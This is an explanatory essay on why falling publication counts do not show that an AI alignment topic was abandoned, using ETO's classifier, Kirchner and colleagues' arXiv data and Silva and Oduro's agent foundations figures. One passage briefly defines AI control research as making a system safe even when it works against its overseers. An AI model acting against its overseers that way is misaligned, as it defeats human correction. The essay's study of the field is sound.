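# Why a fall in publication counts does not show that an alignment topic was abandoned

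## What a publication count measures and what "abandoned" means

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend. It is part of AI safety, a wider field that also covers accidents, bias and deliberate attacks on AI systems. Alignment work ranges from mathematics about idealised agents to tests on commercial chatbots. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a team that develops methods for training its models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and checks whether they stay that way in many circumstances.

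Alignment research is spread across many venues, not collected in a single journal. Many authors post preprints, which have usually not yet been peer reviewed, on the repository arXiv. Some submit to the large machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS). Others write for the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for the field. *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, an introduction published there, put the membership at about 50 to 100 people, who could post without review and promote other people's posts. Laboratories also publish on their own sites. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, for example, carries short research reports and announcements of tools such as Petri, an open-source program for auditing models. A result may appear in several of these places or in only one.

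Because the literature is so scattered, people often judge a topic by counting papers, and when the count falls they tend to conclude that researchers have given up on it. Scholars who study science also use paper counts to judge the state of a field. Singh, Barme and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields*, sorted about 1.45 million arXiv papers by their author-chosen subject tags and tracked each field's yearly share of all arXiv papers. They fitted a single-peaked curve to each field and divided it into stages, the last two of which they named early and late decay. A field enters late decay once 84% of the area under its fitted curve lies in the past. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) places AI topics in a life cycle partly by how fast their paper counts grew over the past two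 years. Both methods are reasonable ways to describe a literature, but neither involves finding out what the researchers were doing.

### How researchers make a count

Anyone counting papers on a topic needs a corpus (the collection of documents to count from) and a classifier (a program or rule that decides which of those documents belong to the topic). They then group the selected documents by year. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), has described its procedure for AI safety in unusual detail, and the description shows how much judgment each step requires.

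ETO's *Documentation* describes a corpus of over 280 million scholarly articles from five sources, including arXiv, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. Software merges duplicates, and when sources give different years for the same article, ETO uses the earliest. The articles are journal papers, working papers, preprints and similar documents, so a post on the Alignment Forum would not normally be included unless its author also turned it into a paper.

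To build the classifier, ETO staff wrote a definition of AI safety research, read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked whether each one fit. Other CSET researchers independently labelled 256 of these articles, and their labels matched ETO's 75% of the time. That is fairly low for people using the same written definition, and it limits how exact any count of this field can be. ETO then wrote 83 rough sorting rules, most of which matched keywords, venues or publication years, and trained a statistical model on the labels the rules produced. When ETO checked the model against hand-labelled articles, 73.1% of the articles it marked as safety research were correctly marked (its precision), and it found 79.8% of the actual safety articles (its recall).

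Missed papers and false matches partly cancel in the total. For every 100 genuine safety articles, the model would return about 109, of which 80 are genuine and 29 are not. The total may therefore be roughly right even though more than a quarter of the articles in it are wrong. This matters little for the size of the whole field but a great deal for a topic with 20 papers a year. The errors may also cancel less in the full corpus, because ETO took some of its hand-labelled articles from safety-relevant conferences and workshops. Where genuine safety papers are rarer, false matches make up more of the result. A classifier that relies on keywords will also miss more papers over time if authors change their vocabulary.

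### The count as a product

One can write the number that comes out of such a procedure as a product of six factors:

recorded count = researchers × works per researcher × fraction released × coverage × fraction recognised × fraction already recorded

The first two factors give the amount of work that people finish in a year, with each joint paper divided among its authors so that it counts once. The fraction released is the share of that work that people outside can read. Coverage is the share of released work that the corpus contains, and the fraction recognised is the share of work in the corpus that the classifier assigns to the topic. The fraction already recorded allows for publication delay, because some of last year's work will not enter the corpus until next year. The fractions are multiplied because each applies to what is left after the one before it.

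Suppose 100 people work on a topic and each finishes two pieces of work a year. Each of the last four factors falls from 0.9 in the first period to 0.7 in the second, because an employer has become a little more secretive, some authors have moved to an outlet outside the corpus, others have adopted a new term, and the newest papers are still in the queue.

| Factor | First period | Second period |
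|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 100 | 100 |
| Works per researcher | 2 | 2 |
| Fraction released | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Coverage | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Fraction recognised | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Fraction already recorded | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Recorded count | 131 | 48 |

The count falls by 63%, although the same people do the same work. Any one of the four changes alone would have lowered it by only 22%. The count would also have fallen from 131 to 48 if about 63 of the 100 researchers had left and nothing else had changed. Conversely, if each of the four fractions rose from 0.7 to 0.9, about 63% of the researchers could leave without the count falling.

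ETO's information about these fractions varies in quality. The recall figure is a direct but approximate measurement of the fraction recognised, though it is an average over all of AI safety and could be much lower for a single topic. For delay, ETO offers only a rule of thumb that data for the most recent two years may be materially incomplete. This is a problem because people often declare a topic in decline based on a two-year period.

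In 2025, ETO stopped using the commercial database Web of Science and lost roughly 7% of the publications it had previously included. ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* reports that the loss was fairly even across regions and fields and had no notable effect on aggregate figures. This is reassuring about counts for AI research as a whole, but less so for a small topic, whose papers might be among the missing 7%.

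ETO says it has "no way of knowing" how much research stays hidden, and that hidden research is likely to include military and commercial work.

Some analysts report the count as a share of a larger body of work, and that share can also fall because the larger body grows.

### How much the definition matters

ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports that about 45,000 articles on AI safety appeared between 2018 and 2023, around 2% of all AI research. The number is large because ETO defines AI safety broadly, as any research focused on making AI systems do their intended job in real conditions with few harmful side effects. This includes research on robustness to noisy or hostile input, explainability, unwanted bias, testing and user training, as well as alignment with human values. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*, a press report on the first edition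 of the count, noted that some people in the field criticise the widening of "AI safety" from existential risk to matters such as bias, while others praise it.

The same definition is narrow in ways that matter for alignment. It excludes research agendas and theoretical argument about the content of ethics. Under its guidelines, a paper whose main contribution is to reframe a problem or pose questions for later research is less likely to qualify, and annotators should leave out unclear cases. Much conceptual alignment work consists of such reframing. ETO also counts only public articles with English titles or abstracts. So it seems quite possible that the 45,000 articles include thousands that an alignment researcher would not recognise as part of the field and omit some that the same researcher considers central.

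*How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, illustrates how much a different choice can change the count. It covers papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model classified each paper by its title and abstract, using a definition of safety centred on frontier models and misalignment, with separate classes for fairness, explainability and truthfulness. The post's yearly figures for 2019 to 2023 add up to 215 safety papers, while ETO's total for nearly the same years is about 200 times as large. Both counts could be accurate, since they measure different things. The post also warns that it excludes workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, which make up a large part of safety work. It finds just 9 papers from 2019 to 2026 on control, the study of how to use an AI system safely even if the system works against its overseers, but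 this does not show that hardly anyone studies control.

A third approach uses citations. CSET grouped publications that cite one another into clusters, then looked for clusters on robustness, interpretability and reward learning (methods by which a system learns what its objective should be). It included only technical work and said the term "AI safety" has no clearly defined boundaries. A topic discussed mainly in forum posts would be unlikely to form a cluster in that corpus.

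Even one organisation's figures can fall because its counting method changed. ETO's second edition attributed 30% of its 45,000 articles, or about 13,500, to authors at American organisations. The current edition, on ETO's *AI safety* page, covers 2019 to 2024 and gives 11,829 American articles, or 21% of the total, which implies a total of around 56,000. The American figure is about an eighth lower, even though the window had moved forward a year and the same page shows American output growing by 66% between 2019 and 2024. The most likely explanation is that ETO had rebuilt the way it assigns authors to organisations and countries between the two editions, a change it had warned would lower some counts. Someone who didn't know about the rebuild could easily have reported the drop as an American retreat from AI safety.

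### What "abandoned" means

A topic is abandoned when a named community has stopped working on the topic's question without answering it or passing it to a successor. Publication counts can also fall in several other situations. To tell these apart, suppose a dozen researchers study whether a person who reads only a machine-written summary can discover that the machine left out something important. They publish ten papers a year until 2023 and none in 2025.

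This community has abandoned the question if all twelve have moved on to unrelated problems, nobody has settled it, nobody else has taken it up under any name, and nobody plans to return to it. The topic is dormant if the group's leader has shelved the project because the experiments need models that can reliably summarise whole books, but has kept the data and means to restart when such models exist. It is absorbed if the twelve are running much the same experiments but now call them "audits of compression", a phrase the classifier does not detect.

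The researchers may have switched to improving a new tool that checks every summary against its source, because it does the same job better. Their old approach is then superseded, but work on the concern behind it continues through the tool. Or a careful experiment may have shown that readers cannot detect omissions in summaries, and everyone may have accepted the result, leaving nothing more to write. That topic is completed. Finally, a company that employed eight of the twelve researchers may have closed its team while the other four continue at a university, with their next papers still under review. In that case, only one organisation has dropped the topic.

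Real cases do not always fit one label. Invariant theory, the study of algebraic expressions that keep their value when the coordinates change, was a busy field in nineteenth-century mathematics. In *Hilbert Revisited*, Buchsbaum recalls that when he was a graduate student, people said David Hilbert's 1890 paper had killed it off. On that account the theory was completed, because Hilbert had settled its central problem. But the paper's theorems became part of the foundation of commutative algebra, so one could equally call much of it absorbed. Kung and Rota (1984) described the theory as "once again at the forefront of mathematics" after a long eclipse, during which other mathematicians had developed the algebra it needed. By their description, it had been dormant. Someone counting papers in the 1920s could hardly have told which of these descriptions would hold up.

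Singh and colleagues' methods would have trouble with such a history. They kept only fields whose activity had a single peak, one of the conditions that reduced their sample from 175 fields to 72, so fields that had clearly faded and come back were likely to be excluded before the analysis of decay began. They acknowledge that a richer model could capture separate waves of interest. *The zbMATH Open Knowledge Graph* (2026), which describes a database of mathematical publications, is more cautious. It notes that ideas can decline and later reappear, and it treats periods of changing activity as starting points for further investigation. How strongly a fall supports abandonment depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the fall if the topic had been abandoned divided by its probability otherwise.

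The definition also requires a named community, and a claim of abandonment needs a period. Fisher's *The Last Invariant Theorists* (1967) traced the careers of the theory's specialists in Britain, America and Germany separately, because the universities where they might have trained successors differed. Fisher observed that a new holder of a mathematics chair often has different interests from the previous one, so a specialty can end at a university because someone retired. In the invented example, "the company abandoned the topic in 2024" may be true while "alignment researchers abandoned the topic in 2024" is false. If the university group closes in 2027, it may then be true that alignment researchers abandoned the topic in 2027. A reader cannot tell what evidence would count against "the topic was abandoned" if the claim names neither a community nor a date.

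## The arXiv drop after 2019 that came from an old reading list

For *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) tried to collect everything that they and other alignment researchers had written. When they plotted the arXiv papers in their collection by year, they saw a "dramatic drop-off" after 2019, while posts on the Alignment Forum rose steeply over the same years. The group suspected a problem with their own data, though someone who saw only the arXiv line could have concluded that researchers were giving up on alignment.

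They started from an existing list instead of searching arXiv itself for alignment papers. Riedel and Deibel had published the list as *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* in December 2020 (TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society profoundly). They then added papers from two other bibliographies, a newsletter and their own reading. In a shorter version for the forum, *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research* (2022), they described themselves as very conservative at this step because they wanted few irrelevant papers in the collection. When a reader asked how they knew that the fall was spurious, one of them replied that many of the lists dated from 2020 or earlier and nobody had updated them.

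A list finished in December 2020 cannot contain a paper from 2021. The later additions filled only part of the gap, so coverage fell. The count would have dropped after 2020 if researchers had abandoned alignment, but it would very probably have dropped even if they had carried on as before. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the drop is almost no evidence of abandonment.

The fall from 2019 to 2020 is harder to explain, because Riedel and Deibel had already found one in their own list. They counted 73 technical safety papers from organisations with a safety focus in 2019 and 50 in 2020. Authors may not yet have told their employers, one of the list's main sources, about new papers. But the same delay should have affected papers on governance and forecasting, and those did not fall. The pandemic was another possible cause, though conference papers on governance and forecasting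 increased that year.

The fall is smaller, from 92 to 82, when papers from everyone are counted, so papers from outside the safety organisations rose from 19 to 32. Blog posts in the list rose from 125 to 161, although the compilers called their selection of posts haphazard. Some of the work may have moved to other authors and outlets. Riedel and Deibel did not claim to know whether it had, and they warned readers against drawing strong conclusions from any of their data.

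### How the group rebuilt the count

Kirchner and his co-authors trained a program to recognise alignment papers and then ran it over a whole section of arXiv.

1. They took the 707 arXiv papers already in their collection as examples of alignment research.
2. For contrast, they gathered 1,679 arXiv papers that those 707 cite and that were not in the collection themselves. These are mostly papers on neighbouring AI topics, so the program had to learn a finer distinction than the one between alignment and, say, chemistry.
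3. They fed each title and abstract to SPECTER, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, which turns a text into a list of 768 numbers (an embedding). Papers on similar subjects get similar lists.
4. They fitted a logistic regression on 80% of the papers. This method gives each of the 768 numbers a weight, adds up the weighted numbers to get a total *z*, and converts it to a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The fitting procedure chooses weights that give alignment papers high scores and contrast papers low ones.
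5. They tested the result on the remaining 20%, on 1,000 papers about quantum physics and on posts from the Alignment Forum.
6. They downloaded every paper in cs.AI, arXiv's section for artificial intelligence, scored them all and kept those above 75%.

On the held-out papers, the classifier reached an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.75. The curve plots correct detections against false alarms as one relaxes the cut-off. An AUC of 0.75 means that if one picks an alignment paper and a contrast paper at random, the alignment paper gets the higher score 75% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%. The AUC is not an accuracy rate, and its match with the 75% cut-off is a coincidence. Kirchner and colleagues called the performance good, but the classifier still ranks one pair in four the wrong way round. It did reliably reject the quantum physics papers, but that is a much easier task.

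The group chose the cut-off after looking at how forum posts scored and skimming some of the papers. The scan added 4,621 papers, more than six times as many as they had collected by hand. With these included, the fall disappeared, and the number of arXiv papers rose about as fast as the number of forum posts.

### Whether the new trend is reliable

The group had good reason to reject the fall, even without the classifier. But the growth they reported instead depends on the classifier, and they did not say how many of the 4,621 papers would pass a manual check.

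Any classifier wrongly accepts some fraction of irrelevant papers (its false-positive rate). If that rate stays the same while the arXiv section grows, the number of wrongly accepted papers grows too. Growth in computer science submissions to arXiv had been accelerating since about 2015. The numbers in the next table are invented and assume that the classifier finds 70% of alignment papers and wrongly accepts 3% of the others.

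| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment papers published | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Alignment papers found (70%) | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Other papers in the section | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
| Other papers wrongly accepted (3%) | 120 | 240 | 480 |
| Recorded count | 190 | 310 | 550 |

The recorded count nearly triples although alignment research has not grown. If alignment papers had halved to 50 by the third year, the program would have recorded 515, and the decline would still have looked like rapid growth.

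One can correct for this if one knows both rates. The true number of alignment papers is

(recorded count − false-positive rate × all papers in the section) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

For the third year this gives (550 − 0.03 × 16,100) ÷ (0.70 − 0.03) = 100, the correct count. But the result is very sensitive to the false-positive rate. Assuming a rate of 2.5% instead of 3% gives about 219 alignment papers, and assuming 3.4% gives about 4. Estimating the rate that precisely would require reading a large sample of cs.AI papers from each year.

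The 75% cut-off is also less strict than it sounds. About 30% of the training papers were alignment papers, and the scores reflect that mixture. A score of 75% means odds of 3 to 1 in favour, up from starting odds of 707 to 1,679, so the text of the paper has multiplied the odds by about 7. If only 3% of cs.AI papers concern alignment (again an invented figure), a paper with the same text has only an 18% chance of being about alignment. This assumes that the rest of cs.AI looks like the contrast papers. Much of it is probably further from alignment and easier to reject, so the true chance may be higher.

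Other errors would have lowered the count. Some of the 1,679 contrast papers may be alignment papers that the conservative hand selection left out, in which case the program learned to reject similar papers. The scan also missed papers filed only under other sections of arXiv, such as machine learning. Most of the examples came from lists made by 2020, so the program may have been worse at recognising newer vocabulary.

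The forum's posts give some independent evidence of growth, because the group downloaded all of them in March 2022 and did not rely on anyone's reading list. The forum only opened in 2018, though, so part of the increase in posts must come from authors adopting a new site. Alignment research probably grew after 2019, but the corrected arXiv curve is weak evidence of how fast.

### What a count of arXiv papers leaves out

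Even a perfect classifier would have found only the alignment research on arXiv. The group's own collection, before they added the cs.AI papers, gives an idea of how much is elsewhere.

| Type of source | Items |
|---|---|
| Alignment Forum posts | 2,138 |
| Other blogs and personal sites | 1,326 |
| Papers on arXiv | 707 |
| Wiki entries | 582 |
| Transcripts of talks and interviews | 494 |
| Newsletter summaries of other works | 420 |
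| Full manuscripts outside arXiv | 372 |
| Books | 23 |

These items differ too much in size for the total to mean anything. A forum post may be a few paragraphs, and a newsletter summary describes a work that may appear in another row. Comparing full manuscripts is fairer, and 372 of those 1,079, or about a third, were outside arXiv.

That third is slightly too high as an estimate for alignment. It includes 49 articles from Distill, an online machine learning journal, and the file list in the project's code repository, *alignment research dataset*, shows that some of these are general explainers, such as "How to Use t-SNE Effectively". Even without all 49, 31% of the manuscripts would be outside arXiv. But the cs.AI scan later added thousands of arXiv papers without a matching search for manuscripts elsewhere, so the true proportion can't be calculated from this collection.

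The gap varies by topic. The group sorted forum posts and arXiv papers into five clusters by their embeddings and named each cluster based on its authors and contents. Work on the foundations of alignment, human values and AI governance tended to appear on the forum, while more applied work, on agents trained by trial and error and on language models, tended to appear on arXiv. The foundations cluster was the largest, with 988 items. An arXiv count would make that topic look small, and if its authors stopped turning posts into papers, the topic would seem abandoned even though discussion continued on the forum.

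Style may exaggerate this split. The group acknowledged that the different formats of forum posts and arXiv papers affect the embeddings, so the program may have separated some items partly by style. Still, one would expect to find theory on a forum, where an author can publish an argument without an experiment and get replies within days.

The foundations cluster also depended on a few people. Stuart Armstrong alone wrote or co-wrote 154 of its items, nearly a sixth. If he had taken a job that left him no time to post, the topic's count could have dropped noticeably, even if everyone else had kept working as before.

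Kirchner and colleagues thought their focus on arXiv and the forum was unlikely to have introduced a strong bias, because authors often cross-post or announce blog posts and reports on the forum. This is a reasonable defence of using both sources together, but it doesn't apply to a count that uses arXiv alone.

### Work that disappears from the record

Indexes also have survivorship bias, because they contain only the works that lasted or that somebody later thought worth listing. This can create an apparent fall in publication counts or hide a real one, depending on which years lose more works.

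Arbital, one of the sites in the 2022 collection, nearly disappeared. Its makers intended it as a successor to Wikipedia, and it held a lot of writing on alignment and mathematics, including about 250,000 words by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of alignment research. The project ended in 2017. According to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* (2025), users later could not log in, and pages loaded slowly or not at all. In February 2025 the LessWrong team worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies alignment, to move the public pages to LessWrong.

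Kirchner and his co-authors had saved 223 entries from Arbital three years earlier. Somebody building a new collection in 2024 might have retrieved far fewer, and so undercounted the years up to 2017. The rescued pages can still be miscounted. *Arbital as single conversational locus*, by alexei and Eric B (2016), keeps its original date of December 2016 at its new address, so a program that reads the displayed date will put it in the right year. A program that uses the import date would put it in 2025, and one that combines a new download with an old copy may count it twice.

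When old works disappear, counts for the early years come out too low, which can hide a decline. Suppose a community wrote 100 pieces on a topic in 2016 and 60 in 2024, and half of the 2016 pieces were on sites that no longer exist. Someone counting today would find 50 pieces from 2016 and 60 from 2024, so a 40% decline would look like 20% growth. Reports that exist only as files on an organisation's website can be lost in the same way, and the 2022 collection contained 323 manuscripts available only as PDFs. Incomplete records have a similar effect. Riedel and Deibel left everything before 2016 out of their analysis, partly because organisations often had no full record of their older papers.

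Lists that select for importance tend to miss recent work. Riedel and Deibel accepted blog posts only if they had become notable in the community, and a post from last month has hardly had time to do that. Suppose authors write 100 posts every year, and 30 of these eventually become notable, but only 10 do so within the first year. The list will show 30 posts for an older year and 10 for the latest one, a fall of two-thirds even though authors wrote just as many posts. A later edition would reveal the mistake by including the missing 20.

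Totals for past years can also shrink between editions. Riedel and Deibel moved preprints to the year of their formal publication, so a 2017 manuscript that a journal printed in 2020 moved from the 2017 total to the 2020 total. In a discussion of the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one of the compilers added several borderline papers at a reader's request and predicted that the next annual review would remove them. An analyst who compares the 2019 total from one edition with the 2021 total from another may be measuring the compilers' decisions.

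Citation searches can undercount early papers. For *i had claude read every ai safety paper since 2020* (2026), the author began with about 350 papers, collected some 8,000 that cite at least three of them, and had Claude pick out the ones on AI safety. The database now holds nearly 4,000. A paper can normally cite only existing work, so this method favours papers written after the starting set. The author expects to have missed papers from 2020 and 2021 in particular, and also found that the database contained nothing from Distill. Its yearly totals would therefore overstate growth, whereas the 2020 reading lists produced a false decline.

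Newer lists also go out of date. Volunteers at StampyAI, a project that answers questions about AI safety, took over the 2022 collection and expanded it into the *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, which reached 14,271 items. But in August 2024 the file page for StampyAI's copy, *alignment-research-dataset*, showed no uploads in the previous nine months, and in 2026 a developer of the dataset's software described that copy as out of date. Anyone who plots it by year without checking the upload dates will see what looks like a collapse in alignment research at the end of 2023. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* (2023) had already complained that existing maps of the field were "mostly too old to guide you".

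Counts taken directly from arXiv avoid this problem but have a new one. In October 2025, arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) a practice of accepting computer science review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted them. Some authors will now post such papers later or elsewhere. Stanford's library, for example, has invited its researchers to deposit them in the Stanford Digital Repository. An analyst who compares arXiv counts from before and after the change should therefore count reviews and position papers separately.

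## Agent foundations: a falling share without a falling count

A topic's share of a literature can fall while researchers publish as much on it as before, because the rest grows. A clear example is agent foundations, the mathematical and conceptual study of what goals, decisions and reasoning are for an idealised agent.

In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva and Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. They mainly asked whether AI safety research addresses harm to Black people, and they concluded that it does not. In an appendix on how the field's make-up has changed, they report that agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025 and "almost disappeared". A reader of that sentence alone could easily conclude that researchers had given up on the topic.

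### Recovering the counts

Silva and Oduro found 34 safety papers in 2020, and agent foundations made up 17.6% of them, or 6 papers. It made up 0.6% of the 1,282 safety papers they found in 2025, or about 8 papers. These counts are calculated from the study's rounded percentages, but no other whole numbers fit. Five papers in 2020 would have been 14.7%, and 7 in 2025 would have rounded to 0.5%.

| | 2020 | 2025 |
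|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations papers (arithmetic) | 6 | 8 |
| All safety papers | 34 | 1,282 |
| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| Agent foundations as a share of safety papers | 17.6% | 0.6% |
| Agent foundations as a share of all accepted papers (arithmetic) | 0.09% | 0.04% |

The six-year total is 37, which leaves 23 papers for the four middle years, or just under 6 a year. So the conferences seem to have accepted a handful of agent foundations papers each year, though the number could have peaked in one of the middle years.

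Agent foundations would have kept its 17.6% share only if the conferences had accepted 226 papers on it in 2025, about six times as many as they accepted in all six years combined.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, also lost share. It fell from 55.9% of safety papers to 32.5%, while the number of papers, again calculated, rose from 19 to about 417. Its falling share therefore does not show that researchers abandoned it. The gains in share went to work on attacking and constraining models, which covers robustness, capability control and threat modelling. Together, these areas grew from 6 papers in 2020, the same number as agent foundations, to about 770 in 2025. Silva and Oduro link this growth to the spread of chat models.

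### Choosing a denominator

The share of safety papers is the right measure of what safety researchers as a whole work on. About 1 in 6 safety papers at the 2020 conferences was on agent foundations, compared with 1 in 160 in 2025.

A topic's share of all accepted papers is a better measure of how much of the conferences' space it gets. For agent foundations, that share fell by a little more than half, from 8.6 papers in every 10,000 to 4.0. Its share of safety papers fell much further, by a factor of 28. Most of the difference is because safety research grew thirteenfold as a share of accepted papers, from 0.5% to 6.4%.

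Neither share is good evidence of whether the people who worked on agent foundations have stopped. The publication count is better evidence, although it still depends on what authors release and where they publish.

Silva and Oduro used shares for a good reason, which was to avoid mistaking the growth of conferences for the growth of a field. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) sorts 150 AI topics into rising, stable and declining groups by their changing proportions, which is a sensible way to describe shifts in attention. But a topic can be classed as declining this way even if more papers appear on it every year.

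Raw counts can also mislead, because they can fall when a conference does not take place. In *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026), which covers 13 conferences, the number of papers in one subfield dipped in 2012 because relevant conferences did not take place that year. Two of Silva and Oduro's ten conferences, NAACL and EAAMO, did not take place in 2020, but they contributed only 3.5% of the papers in 2025, so their absence makes little difference here.

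### Whether the changes could be chance

With so few papers, the count would vary from year to year even if nothing about the field changed. A reviewer is unusually harsh, or an author misses a deadline and submits the following year. The usual model for this kind of variation is the Poisson distribution. If the conferences accept an average of μ papers a year on a topic, and the papers arrive independently of one another, the probability of exactly *k* papers in a given year is

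e^(−μ) × μ^k ÷ k!

With an average of 6 papers a year, the count would be exactly 6 in only 16% of years. It would be 3 or lower, or 9 or higher, in about three years out of ten.

We can also work backwards from a count of 6 to the averages compatible with it. The lower limit of the 95% interval is the average at which the probability of a count of 6 or more would be only 2.5%. The upper limit is the average at which the probability of a count of 6 or fewer would also be 2.5%. Health statisticians often need these limits for rare deaths, and the State of Indiana's *Indiana Infant Mortality Report* lists factors by which to multiply the count to obtain them.

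| Count | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (2020) | 6 × 0.367 = 2.2 | 6 × 2.177 = 13.1 |
| 8 (2025) | 8 × 0.432 = 3.5 | 8 × 1.970 = 15.8 |

The two ranges mostly overlap, so the rise from 6 to 8 is no evidence of growth, and it doesn't rule out a decline. Comparing the two counts directly gives a 95% interval for the change in the underlying average, from a fall of about 60% to a more than fourfold rise.

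Silva and Oduro collected every main-track paper, so their count of 6 for 2020 has no sampling error. The interval matters when the 6 is used as a sign of how much research was going on. Some people in public health argue that death rates need no interval because every death is counted, but Washington State's guidance rejects this argument on the grounds that random processes influence how many deaths occur. The CDC, the American public health agency, likewise treats a complete count as one of many results that the same circumstances could have produced. It advises considerable caution with small counts, and suggests that random variation is relatively large below about 100 events.

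A publication count can fall by chance even if nothing has changed. In that case, each paper from a pair of years is equally likely to belong to either year, like a coin toss. Six papers in one year and none in the next is like six tosses all landing the same way, which happens 3% of the time. With seven papers, a split at least as uneven as six to one happens 12.5% of the time. The next table uses the same calculation to show how far larger counts would have to fall before chance became an unlikely explanation, with the usual 5% threshold.

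| Papers in the earlier year | Highest later count that chance would rarely produce | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 100% |
| 8 | 1 | 88% |
| 10 | 2 | 80% |
| 20 | 8 | 60% |
| 50 | 31 | 38% |
| 100 | 73 | 27% |

A topic with 6 conference papers in a year would have to fall to zero before we could distinguish the drop from chance, so a real decline would usually go unnoticed. If half the researchers left and the average dropped from 6 papers a year to 3, the chance of a year with no papers would be only 5%. Pooling several years helps somewhat, since a topic with 18 papers in one three-year period would need to fall to 7 in the next, rather than to zero.

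These thresholds are probably too lenient, because papers don't arrive independently. One research group may have three related papers accepted in the same year and none the year after, so real counts vary more than the Poisson model predicts.

The fall in the topic's share of safety papers is far too large to be chance. Silva and Oduro use Wilson intervals, a standard method for proportions, which give a range of 8% to 34% for 6 papers out of 34 and 0.3% to 1.2% for 8 out of 1,282. The starting share is still very imprecise, and their chart marks years with fewer than 50 safety papers as unstable.

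The fall in the share of all accepted papers is less certain. The State of Oregon's *Oregon Vital Statistics Report 2004* describes how to put limits on a rate based on few events by multiplying it by factors like Indiana's. For agent foundations, this gives 3.2 to 18.8 papers per 10,000 for 2020 and 1.7 to 7.8 for 2025. A more direct test is to assume that the topic's share of accepted papers never changed and that the 14 papers fell into the two years at random, in proportion to the size of the conferences. Six or more would then land in 2020 about 12% of the time. So the topic's share of the conferences may have halved, but the evidence is weak.

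### Papers outside the ten conferences

Silva and Oduro included only main-track papers, so they left out workshops, journals, preprints and industry reports. Of the ten conferences on their list, four cover machine learning, three cover language processing and three cover AI ethics. None specialises in game theory or rational choice theory, where one might expect some agent foundations papers to appear. Theorists also publish much of their work on forums.

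*Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, a survey by Arb Research, suggests how much work a count of conference papers could miss. Its compilers processed the year's arXiv papers on alignment and all posts on the Alignment Forum. They list 10 outputs under agent foundations and have separate entries for three closely related topics: tiling agents, which concerns agents that modify themselves (4 outputs), the learning-theoretic agenda (6) and natural abstractions (10). Together, these entries contain up to 30 outputs, in a year when the ten conferences accepted 8 papers on agent foundations.

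The two figures are not directly comparable. A forum post takes less work than a conference paper, and Silva and Oduro may have defined the topic differently. The compilers also spent only about two hours on each entry, and one reader reported that an unrelated entry contained invented titles. Still, there was clearly agent foundations work in 2025 that a count of conference papers would not include.

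Some researchers may produce nothing that a conference would accept. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* lists a small group of theorists, several of whom reappear under agent foundations in the 2025 edition. It describes the group's output as "mostly exposition", and according to a comment, the group averaged about two full-time researchers over 2024. Machine learning conferences rarely accept pure exposition, so the group could have doubled in size or closed without changing Silva and Oduro's count.

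### How the definition of safety changes the result

Silva and Oduro define safety narrowly, as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable AI systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They put work on robustness and explanation for narrower models in a separate class called reliability.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) covers a much wider range of work. Roytburg and Miller collected papers from twelve conferences, kept those that matched at least one of 216 keywords on safety or ethics, and had a language model check each match. Their definition of safety includes robustness, uncertainty and verification. They too left out journals and preprints.

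Silva and Oduro compared their classification with Roytburg and Miller's by matching paper titles. Of the 1,882 matched papers that Roytburg and Miller classify as safety, Silva and Oduro classify only 27.3% as safety.

| Silva and Oduro's class | Share of the 1,882 papers | Papers (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| General machine learning | 32.1% | 604 |
| Reliability | 31.0% | 583 |
| Safety | 27.3% | 514 |
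| Ethics | 9.6% | 181 |

This comparison used their first, more inclusive screening. A second stage removed papers in which safety was only a side note, which were 31% of those the first stage had classified as safety. The two teams could therefore report very different shares for agent foundations even if they agreed on which papers belonged to it.

Suppose a broader definition added 300 reliability papers to the 2020 total and 1,000 to the 2025 total (both numbers are invented). The same 6 and 8 papers would then make up 1.8% of safety research in 2020 and 0.35% in 2025, a fivefold fall rather than the 28-fold fall under the narrow definition. Much of the published fall is so large because very few papers counted as safety research in 2020.

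The definition also affects which agent foundations papers get counted. The language model saw only titles and abstracts. A theorist who proves a result about rational agents might describe it only as decision theory, perhaps because conference reviewers prefer that. The model would then probably class the paper as general machine learning. Silva and Oduro's figures therefore count agent foundations papers whose authors presented them as safety research.

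Classification errors could also have inflated the 2025 count. Silva and Oduro had a second language model repeat part of the work, and the two models' broad subject groups matched for 85% of the papers both classified. This test doesn't give an error rate for agent foundations specifically. But if the first model had mistakenly assigned just 0.5% of the other 1,274 safety papers from 2025 to agent foundations, those errors would account for 6 of the 8 papers counted under the topic that year. The same error rate would have added almost none in 2020, when there were only 28 other safety papers, so false matches could hide a real decline here, as they could in the arXiv scan.

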